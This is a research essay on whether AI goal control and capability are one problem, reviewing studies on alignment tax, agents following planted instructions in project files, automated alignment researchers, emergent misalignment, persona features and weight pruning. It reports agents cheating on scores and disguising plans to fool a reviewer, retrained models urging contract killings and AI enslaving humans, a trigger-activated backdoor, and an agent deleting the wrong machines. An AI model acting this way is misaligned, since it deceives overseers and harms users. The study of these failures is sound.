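Companies have since adopted a version of the view. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose founders announced that it would approach safety and capabilities "in tandem".

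Both statements go on to treat safety and capabilities as different things. Altman wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, and Safe Superintelligence planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Both aims make sense only if the two can progress at different rates, but these companies believe that progress on one depends heavily on progress on the other.

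There are commercial and scientific reasons to think that goal control and capability are one research problem. Customers pay for systems that do as they ask, so a company that wants to sell its models has to work on their goals. Working out what a person wants is an ability, and a more capable model should be better at it. Researchers also need capable models to test their methods on, because some kinds of bad behaviour don't appear in weak ones. Each of these reasons is at least partly true, and each can now be checked against evidence.

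### What customers pay for, and what it costs

The commercial argument got its best support from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. It trained the model further, first by imitation and then with rewards based on people's preferences. Human judges preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

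The small model's advantage came from responding to requests as requests, not from having more knowledge. GPT-3 often continued a request as if it were a piece of text. The extra training also took little computing. For the 175-billion-parameter version, the reward training used about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A company that didn't train its model to follow requests would have wasted most of the value of a very expensive system.

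However, the reward training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an *alignment tax*. They reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reward training, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on a few tests. The training also made the model more likely to do what users wanted, even when that was harmful. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

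If controlling a model's goals and making it capable were the same problem, safety training would not reduce capability. Researchers still find that it does in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason and trained them to be safe. Training on brief refusals made the models much safer but considerably less accurate at reasoning. Training on safe answers that kept the long reasoning reduced accuracy less, but also improved safety less.

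A later study shows how easily people can reduce a model's capabilities by accident when they try to correct its faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked 28 researchers, all with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, for ways to correct faults such as deception in small open-weight models. The study discarded any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. For three of those faults, no idea improved the results on every test of the fault without significantly lowering the model's other scores.

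The check was fairly lenient. A method failed only if the range of statistical uncertainty around the trained model's score lay entirely below the range around the original's. If each range extended 3 points above and below the score, a model could lose almost 6 points and still pass. Passing therefore doesn't mean the model lost no capability, and the check can't detect losses in skills it doesn't cover.

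How much capability a model loses when it is trained to have good goals seems to depend mostly on the method. Training on Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AIs lowered scores on tests of ability by only a few points, and mixing in pretraining text recovered much of what InstructGPT had lost. This is good news for anyone who wants capable systems with good goals, but it doesn't make goal control and capability one problem. Engineers can often make a car both lighter and safer with a better design, but they still have to test it for both.

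### Do safety tests measure ability?

If safety and capability were closely tied, more capable models would do better on tests of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) checked whether they do. The researchers collected the scores of many models on standard tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of the differences between them:

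capability(i) = w₁z(i,1) + w₂z(i,2) + … + wₖz(i,k)

Here z(i,j) is how many standard deviations model i scores above or below the average on test j. The weights w make the resulting number vary as much as possible between models (statisticians call this the first principal component). Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this number and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

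Many safety tests ranked models in much the same order as capability tests did. These included tests of moral knowledge, ratings of how well chatbots satisfy users, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. On other safety tests, the link with capability was weak or negative. For instance, more capable models weren't reliably less biased, nor did they reliably behave better in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that scores harmful and power-seeking choices. They also contained more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

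Ren and colleagues worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". They wanted safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability alone doesn't solve. Their results support the view that goal control and capability are one problem for some things people call safety, and count against it for others. The tests that track ability mostly measure knowledge, whether of facts or of right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI scores a model's actions.

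A correlation of this kind also doesn't show what causes what. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would make safety rise with capability even if the two required quite different work. Safety could also fall as capability rises, if a company trained its strongest models mainly to finish tasks.

### Knowing what people want

Dai and colleagues' experiments on vague requests come closer to isolating the ability to understand people. The 14 models they tested were almost equally good at finding a product when told exactly what to find, but they differed widely when the user was vague. Their average ranking scores then ran from 0.28 to 0.81, where 0 means putting the right product last and 1 means putting it first.

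That comparison has two weaknesses. The models scored equally on a test that was fairly easy for all of them, so they could still have differed in general ability. Also, ranking the products at random would average 0.5, so the weakest model did worse than chance by this measure, although it put the right product first more often than chance. Some of the spread in scores may come from how models order very similar products and have little to do with understanding the user.

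On harder tasks, where the models differed in ability, ability mattered more. It explained 43 per cent of the variation between models in recognising which piece of professional work the user wanted, and 50 per cent for programming and other terminal tasks. A further 39 per cent in both areas came from something unrelated to ability, though the evidence for this was weaker for professional work. Models that identified the right task in one area also tended to do so in the others, even after the researchers adjusted for ability.

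Dai and colleagues also tried to find out what the weaker models lacked. They had 50 people take the assistant's place, talk to a simulated shopper and guess the product. The people were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the typical model and 37 per cent for the best. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, the typical model's success rate rose to 49.5 per cent. The study used only five products, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models could evidently work out what the shopper wanted once somebody had asked the right questions.

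Part of the problem is when a model stops asking questions and starts work. GPT-5.4 started after one or two exchanges whether the task was shopping, office work or programming, while Alibaba's smallest Qwen model typically waited for six to eight. Waiting wasn't enough to do well, since that Qwen model was also the worst at ranking products. But GPT-5.4 started early in all three kinds of work, which looks more like a habit than a gap in knowledge.

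Habits like this can change without a new model. After Dai and colleagues trained the small Qwen model with rewards, it was confidently wrong in 19 per cent of conversations instead of 53, and found the right product in 24 per cent instead of 15. Most of the change was in its confidence. It still put the wrong product first in about three-quarters of conversations, but was usually unsure when it did.

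Understanding people is partly an ability, and a more capable model will often be better at it. But the usual measures of capability miss a large part of it, so a company that relied on them could easily build a stronger model that is no better at finding out what its users mean.

### Doing the task and nothing else

An agent that can find out what a user wants may still do more than the user wants. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No More, No Less* with agents that type commands and edit files in a computer terminal. They started with 89 tasks, such as repairing a damaged code repository or recovering a database, from Terminal-Bench, a standard test of such agents. They removed a necessary detail from each task's instructions and hid it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a program. Next to it they placed a distractor, an instruction unrelated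 to the task, such as creating a marker file or keeping a log.

An agent that obeys everything it reads will finish the job and also do the irrelevant chore. An agent that ignores everything it reads will avoid the chore but fail the job. Mavali and colleagues therefore combined two rates:

T = U × R

U is how often the agent completes a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could do with full instructions. R is how often the agent leaves the distractor alone after seeing it. T, the task alignment score, is high only if both U and R are high. The table shows results for six of the ten agents.

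| Agent | Solves ordinary tasks | Uses the cue (U) | Resists the distractor (R) | Task alignment (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly equal in ability, but Opus scored three times as high on task alignment. Qwen also scored higher than GPT-5.5, though it solved fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models at using the cue, but it lost points because it usually carried out the irrelevant instruction as well.

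The method from *Safetywashing* helps explain these results. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation between solving ordinary tasks and using the cue is about 0.70. The correlation between solving ordinary tasks and resisting the distractor is about −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few agents. Finding and using relevant information improves with ability, as the one-problem view predicts, but resisting the distractor doesn't, at least in these models. Differences in resisting the distractor also explain most of the differences in the combined score.

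GPT-5.5's low score may exaggerate how badly it serves people. The distractors were harmless instructions in project files, which programmers often want an agent to follow. If a project's notes say to keep a log, an agent that keeps one might be behaving appropriately. But the user hadn't asked for it, and an agent that acts on any plausible instruction it finds will eventually find one from someone who isn't acting in the user's interest.

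Developers can't fix this by telling agents to distrust everything in their surroundings. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences meant to stop agents from following stray instructions, and when these suppressed the distractor, they mostly suppressed the useful cue too. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the task, so the remedy involves an ability, and Opus 4.7 shows that current models can have it. GPT-5.5 probably has much of this ability too, since it used the cue so well, but it didn't treat an instruction's irrelevance as a reason not to follow it.

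This also shows the limits of the commercial argument. GPT-5.5 was a leading product and finished more jobs than any other agent in the study. A customer who checks whether the job is done will be satisfied, and may never notice an extra file. Customers reward companies for goal control where they can see the results, but a company has less reason to prevent mistakes that stay hidden until they do damage. OpenAI later measured overreach in its own staff's coding sessions, so customers aren't the only source of pressure.

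### Do researchers need the most capable models?

Altman's remark about OpenAI's best safety work is plausible, because some problems appear only in capable systems. GPT-5.6 Sol could delete the wrong virtual machines because it was good enough for people to let it manage them. Researchers can't learn how a model that programs well behaves after hours of unsupervised work by studying one that can barely write a program.

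Methods that work on small models don't always work as well on larger ones, either. The stories about well-behaved AIs improved behavior much more in Tice and colleagues' small models than in OpenAI's larger one. A laboratory that had tested the idea only on small models would have been too confident in it.

On the other hand, researchers can learn a lot from weak models. Chen and colleagues developed their methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, then applied the best methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. Even the larger models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, but the result suggests that not every experiment requires the most capable system available.

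The argument also conflates using a capable model with building a more capable one. Astronomers need good telescopes, but building telescopes and studying stars are still separate fields, and an astronomer can spend a career using an instrument that somebody else built. Safety researchers could likewise work for years on the models that exist today. Someone had to build those models first, so Goertzel was right that researchers were unlikely to develop a complete theory before they had any experience. But that doesn't mean developers have to build the next model before researchers understand the current one.

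A company might reply that its safety researchers need a new model because its competitors will build one anyway. That may be true, but the argument is about competition and would apply even if the two kinds of research had nothing in common.

### Using capable models to do the research

Capable models can also do some of the research on goal control, which is the most direct way capability could help. Chen and colleagues' main experiment tested this with automated researchers, which were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own model. Each group of five agents worked on one of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), exploiting loopholes in a task and hiding uncertainty.

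Each of the five agents read the existing research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

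For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, it has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. If a method closes 50 per cent of the gap on two tests and 5 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 35 per cent but the geometric mean is only about 23. A method that leaves any one test unimproved scores zero. With an ordinary average, an agent could do well by learning to pass one test without changing the model's behaviour more generally. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't generalise.

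The agents improved the models on all ten faults. In each case the leading method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further trials mostly held up when another AI spent several turns trying to provoke bad behaviour. The faults didn't disappear, though. In some sycophancy runs, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

The best automated methods also beat the best human ideas for all seven faults that the 28 researchers had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. People had up to eight hours to write down an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents got feedback, and their result for each fault was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky ones, so it isn't surprising that they beat a few untested human ideas. But the agents cost about 4 dollars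 an hour to run, compared with 150 dollars for a human researcher, so a laboratory could afford the extra attempts.

The agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from. Most of their methods weren't very original. On sycophancy, 98 per cent were variations on one published approach, which trains the model on answers of its own that don't give in to the user. This suggests that much of the work of correcting known faults is trial and error with existing techniques, which capable models can now do cheaply.

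These results support the idea that capability helps with goal control. They also show that the two can be separated, because the agents changed how the target models behaved but left those models' measured abilities roughly the same. A laboratory can therefore use one capable model to help direct another without making the second more capable.

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a company would need. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults together in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some training in good behaviour, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early Opus scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's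 full training, scored 72 per cent.

Sonnet was optimising for this audit, while Anthropic had trained the comparison model for many other purposes too, so the 65 per cent figure probably overstates Sonnet's relative performance. The two models were also very close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The experiment shows that a model can help to train a near equal, but not whether it could do the same for a much more capable successor.

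Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. In other cases an agent built training data to imitate a test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. But the monitor looked for cheating after the fact, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to evade it. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself, and the research would then produce models that only appeared to have better goals.

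The most important limit is that the agents need something to measure. They could work on deception because people had already built tests for it, but they would have nothing to optimise for if a fault was new or too rare to show up in testing. The tests are also only stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how companies make their models more capable.

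Chen and colleagues also worry that slow experiments will make alignment improve more slowly than capability, where it is easier to tell whether a change has worked. An agent could test many cures for sycophancy in a small model in two days because each test took only half an hour of training. But a fault that appears only after a model has worked alone for days could take many runs of that length just to observe.

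## Whether a trained model's goals can be changed without changing its abilities

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers made small models less deceptive while leaving their scores in mathematics and general knowledge roughly the same. Other researchers have instead made well-behaved models behave badly, or disabled a tiny part of them, and then looked at what else changed.

The main views lead to different expectations about these experiments. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with either result, because it requires only that a model with the same skills and worse goals could exist. People who expect to give a system its goals late in development should expect a little training to change only the conduct the trainer wants to change, without affecting the model's skills. If goal control and capability are one problem, worse conduct should usually come with worse performance. Yudkowsky's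 2013 argument concerns side effects more than skills. If no single part of a system holds its goals, an attempt to change one goal will probably change other things too.

### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2025, and a version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The original model almost never wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80 per cent of the time, as laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports. That was the intended result, but about 20 per cent of the retrained model's answers to questions unrelated to programming were also misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It suggested that a user who was fed up with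 her husband hire a contract killer, and in other answers it proposed that AI should enslave humans.

The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. They also saw it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and in some experiments it affected up to half of the answers, according to El Espectador's *¿Esclavizar a los humanos?*. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers, who rated the actual results as highly surprising, to judge a range of possible results, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

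The Decoder reports two control experiments that produced no misalignment. One trained a model on the same requests with secure code. The other used the insecure code, but the users in the examples had asked for it for educational purposes. The assistant's answers were identical in this second version, so the flawed code can't have caused the damage by itself. The answers implied that the assistant was sabotaging a user in the original version and helping a teacher in the educational one. The quantity of data also mattered, since 500 different examples produced little misalignment.

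Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it didn't depend on code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of wrong advice in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. All the models became broadly misaligned. For example, the one trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields didn't have this effect. The result also didn't depend on earlier safety training, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests changed about as much.

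The researchers also produced broad misalignment using rewards alone. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers without giving it any to copy, and it too became misaligned in many of the tests. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, and rewards mostly reinforce behaviour a model can already produce. The result therefore suggests that o3-mini was already capable of broad misbehaviour before this training.

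### What happened to ability

A model that starts writing insecure code or giving dangerous medical advice may have lost some of its skill or knowledge, so researchers have to test ability separately to tell whether only its behaviour changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* for eight open-weight models, training each on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Their benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. It leaves out test questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained to give bad medical advice is not scored on its medical advice.

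For each kind of behaviour, they measured the change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in half of the tests before training and three-quarters afterwards has a shift of 0.5, as does one that goes from never doing something to doing it half the time. The table gives each model's average shift and the change in its average score on tests of science, school mathematics and following instructions. The last column gives the change in how often its answers made sense.

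| Model | Average shift in bad behaviour | Ability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

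Six of the eight models kept nearly all their measured ability. Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case, because its conduct became much worse while its ability fell by less than 2 points. Ministral's conduct changed most, but it also lost the most ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability, yet its conduct changed less than half as much, so loss of ability doesn't explain the whole pattern.

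The last column shows that most of the models gave sensible answers considerably less often after training, even when their test scores held up. Domingues and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the training, since the models that lost the most coherence weren't always the ones that became most misaligned. They scored behaviour only on the coherent answers, so the shifts describe what the models did when they were still making sense. The claim that ability stayed the same is therefore true of short tests with definite answers but doubtful for open-ended conversation.

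How far bad conduct spreads depends on the model and the training, so the 20 per cent figure for GPT-4o isn't a general rate. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method adjusted only some parts of its unusual design. Training on the insecure code that started this research produced no misaligned answers in these models on eight of Betley and colleagues' original questions, although it did increase discrimination.

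### One change moves many values

Emergent misalignment is evidence against the idea that bad values make a model less capable, or that a capable model must have good values. Llama-3.3-70B remained about as good at mathematics and science after its conduct got worse. This is somewhat encouraging for people who expect to give systems their goals late, because if harmful training can change conduct and leave ability mostly intact, helpful training should be able to as well.

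But when the trainers in these experiments changed one habit, the model's conduct towards spouses, strangers and humanity in general also changed, and it began recommending contract killers, which nobody had asked for. Its values could mostly be changed without changing its abilities, but changing one value changed others too. A company that wanted to adjust one value might cause many other changes that it hadn't thought to test for.

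Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on one narrow task with several different learning schedules, hoping that one would teach the task without these side effects on the rest of the model's conduct. None of the runs that learned the task equally well had better broad alignment. The experiment tested only learning schedules, which are one of the things a trainer can vary.

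But the values don't all move by the same amount. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of retrained models that gave misaligned answers to the eight original questions at exactly the same rate. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the models' shifts differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. The overall rate predicted the average shift well (the correlation was 0.84) but was poor at predicting which behaviours had shifted. Of two models with the same rate, one might have become more flattering and the other more deceptive.

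In these models, changing one part of the behavior often changed the rest too, which doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's claim that an error in a tenth of a utility function wouldn't show up in the other nine-tenths. This makes precise adjustments harder but mistakes easier to notice, because a model trained on flawed code may reveal the problem in its answer to a question about a marriage. However, ordinary questions wouldn't expose another version that Betley and colleagues trained, which misbehaved only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt.

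### A villain in the network

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why bad code was connected to contract killers. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent each list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Some features correspond to things people can recognise, such as sarcasm.

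They compared how active each feature was before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. Then they tested whether these features caused the bad behaviour or merely accompanied it. Each feature has a direction, d, in the space of activations, and researchers can *steer* the model by adding some amount of it:

new activations = old activations + α × d

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Wang and colleagues looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when strengthened and made the misaligned models behave better when suppressed, with no more than 10 per cent of answers becoming incoherent. They concentrated on the ten strongest, and called the most powerful the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others involve sarcasm or deliberately terrible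 advice.

Their explanation is that a model can already imitate villains after pretraining, so when later training rewards or demonstrates sabotage, strengthening a villain persona is an efficient way to make sabotage more likely. That persona has other habits, which then appear in unrelated conversations. This would explain why training on the same code was harmless when the requests were for educational examples, since a helpful teacher would be more likely than a villain to give those answers. It also fits the finding that some reasoning models, after training with rewards for bad answers, sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona in what they wrote before answering.

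Other groups have found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and steering misaligned models the other way brought the rate nearly back to its original level. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This doesn't establish that those stories created the features. Adding stories about badly behaved AIs to pretraining made Tice and colleagues' models only slightly worse, but a model may learn about villainy from all sorts of fiction.

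Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of harmful training work through the same parts of a model. *Attention heads* are the parts of a language model that move information between words. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the heads in several separately trained models by how strongly they were connected with misaligned answers, and three of the top five locations were the same in every model.

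If a few shared features control so much of a model's conduct, misconduct may be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had apparently removed the misaligned persona without fully removing the coding habit that first brought it out.

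The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests. It did give misaligned answers when the proportion was higher. However, the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for, and they compared the model before and after a short period of training. Finding an unknown fault after months of varied training would be much harder.

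### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead made permanent changes to the model's parameters, or weights. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same weights to produce harmful answers as it uses for everything else.

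They first collected harmful answers to about 400 dangerous requests from a copy of the model that no longer refused. For each answer they calculated the model's *loss*, L = −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss is low when the harmful answer is likely. They then scored every weight w in the network:

score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

The second term is the slope of the loss, or how quickly L rises as w increases. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w, which is the score with its sign reversed. A weight with a negative score therefore helps to produce the harmful answer. For example, if w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.02, the score is −0.01, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the answer about 1 per cent less likely. The real scores are averages over all the answers.

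A weight that helps with harmful answers may also help with grammar, so Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and their answers. This time they ignored the sign of the score, to protect any weight with a large influence. They listed the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, removed those that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set the rest of the list to zero. They chose the length of each list by testing different settings on held-out requests.

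The remaining weights made up between about 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest of the three main models. Removing them greatly reduced harmful answers in all three models, including in tests designed to get past a model's refusals. In the hardest of these tests, the models' harmfulness scores fell by 82 to 95 per cent on the requests used to choose the settings, while their accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than 5 points. The effect was smaller on new requests, where Llama's score in the hardest test fell from about 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a fully harmful answer.

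The choice of weights mattered. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, of similar size and from the same parts of the network, did almost nothing. Removing weights identified from one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For instance, removing those that helped with requests for malware reduced hate speech too.

The altered models kept most of their ordinary abilities, though their ability to follow instructions declined most. They also became too cautious, an alignment tax that a test of knowledge could miss. Llama went from refusing 2 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance to refusing 70 per cent. The two Qwen models usually still answered such questions, but often apologised first.

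To check whether a method like this can isolate anything, Orgad and colleagues used it to remove factual knowledge, looking for the weights that helped the models answer trivia questions. As the models got worse at trivia, they also got worse at giving harmful answers, roughly in proportion. The researchers couldn't find a setting that removed one ability and kept the other. This supports their claim that these models organise harmful answers in an unusual way. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the harmfulness score rewards specific information, and a model that is losing factual knowledge can provide less of it.

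### Training creates the separation

The separation was much weaker in models that had only been pretrained. In an easier test, again allowing trivia accuracy to fall by at most 5 points, Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmful answers by 92 per cent in the finished Llama model but by only 48 per cent in its pretrained version.

OLMo-3-7B, which has published copies from each stage of its training, shows roughly when the separation appears. After training by imitation, removing weights seemed to work well, but mainly because it made the model refuse more. When the researchers prevented refusals, the reduction was only 39 per cent. It was 83 per cent after the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer good answers to bad ones. Safety training that seems shallow may therefore also reorganise what lies behind the refusal.

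Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control the training, so something else that changed between these stages could be responsible. The pretrained Qwen models already showed some separation, perhaps because their pretraining text contained examples of refusals. Even so, the pattern counts against the view that separability is a fixed property of neural networks. Harmful conduct was fairly hard to separate from ability at first, and later training seems to have made it easier.

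Orgad and colleagues could switch off refusals by changing weights in only five to seven neighbouring layers, but they found no similarly small group of layers that accounted for harmful answers. The few weights behind those answers are scattered through much of the network, so an engineer still has no single component to replace. Removing these weights also doesn't give the model a replacement behaviour, and controlling its goals requires a developer to choose one.

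The same method gave a more encouraging result for emergent misalignment. The researchers trained one copy of a model on bad medical advice, used it to identify the weights responsible, and removed those weights from the original model. When they then trained the altered model on bad medical advice, it learned to give the advice but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases this also worked when they identified the weights using bad advice on one subject, such as extreme sports, and trained the altered model on bad advice about another. So a narrow change doesn't have to shift many values at once, even though Zhang and colleagues couldn't prevent this by changing the learning schedule. However, one of the models lost significant programming ability.

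Removing the weights behind harmful answers was much less effective against emergent misalignment. A model's readiness to help with a dangerous request seems largely distinct from its tendency to volunteer malicious advice.

### Willingness, knowledge and goals

These experiments, which people often describe as changing a model's values or goals, might have changed any of at least three things. *Willingness* to do harm is a readiness to give a harmful answer or take a harmful step when the occasion arises. *Knowledge* of how to do harm is the information and skill needed to do it. A *standing goal* is one that the system keeps pursuing in different situations without being asked. A pharmacist knows how to poison people but is unwilling to explain it to a stranger. A poisoner may be just as unwilling, because talking about it could interfere with his plans.

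Orgad and colleagues mostly changed their models' willingness to give harmful answers. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers fairly well, although Llama also became much more likely to call a harmless request harmful. When the researchers retrained the models on just 30 harmful examples, much of the old behaviour came back. Thirty examples can't teach a model chemistry, computer security and fraud, so the models must already have had most of that knowledge. The recovery was incomplete, however, and some of the new answers had the form of a harmful answer but no useful content.

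What Orgad and colleagues removed seems to lie somewhere between a model's willingness to produce harmful answers and its ability to produce them. They describe it as an ability, which is reasonable, but 30 examples can largely restore it. "Willingness" isn't quite right either, because when an altered model couldn't refuse, it often produced nonsense, such as the same letter repeated. An unwilling person who is forced to speak doesn't usually lose the ability to speak.

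The work on emergent misalignment is also mainly evidence about willingness. Nobody has shown that a model that writes that AI should enslave humans would take even a first step towards doing so, much less continue over many steps. The nearest thing to a goal in these studies appeared in models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming problems. These models passed the ordinary misalignment test but were more inclined to deceive people and sabotage oversight. A model that played a villain consistently through a long task would act much as if it had the villain's goals, but these studies don't establish that the character lasts that long.

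The difference matters for a model like Sol, because the user wants it to delete virtual machine 2, but deleting machine 6 would be a serious mistake. OpenAI has to change what Sol is trying to achieve over a whole session, so that staying within its permission matters more than finishing the task. It can't solve the problem by removing the weights that make Sol willing to delete things, because the user wants some things deleted.

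An experiment to settle this question would need agents that can work alone for days. Researchers could train two copies of the same model to run a simulated company, giving one the goal of serving customers well and the other the goal of taking over the market. They would first have to show that the agents had these as lasting goals. Each agent should return to its goal after an interruption, find another way when blocked, and keep pursuing the goal in a different business with instructions that don't mention it.

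The researchers would then try to turn the market-seeking agent into one that serves customers, by steering it, removing weights or retraining it briefly. They would compare the result with the agent that had always served customers, and with a copy of the market-seeking agent given the same amount of retraining on neutral material. All the agents would also do long assignments unrelated to either goal, because an agent can pass a short mathematics test after losing the ability to carry out a plan. Finally, the researchers would train the agents on new skills for a while, and give them chances to dominate the market when nobody seemed to be watching.

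If the converted agent still served customers, planned as well as before and showed no other changes in its values, a developer could reasonably expect to be able to replace a capable system's goals. If it could no longer manage long assignments, that would support the one-problem view much better than any of the current experiments do. If it served customers for weeks, then cornered the market the first time it could do so unobserved, the researchers would have changed its willingness to act on its original goal but not the goal itself.

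## Whether control over goals keeps up as capabilities grow

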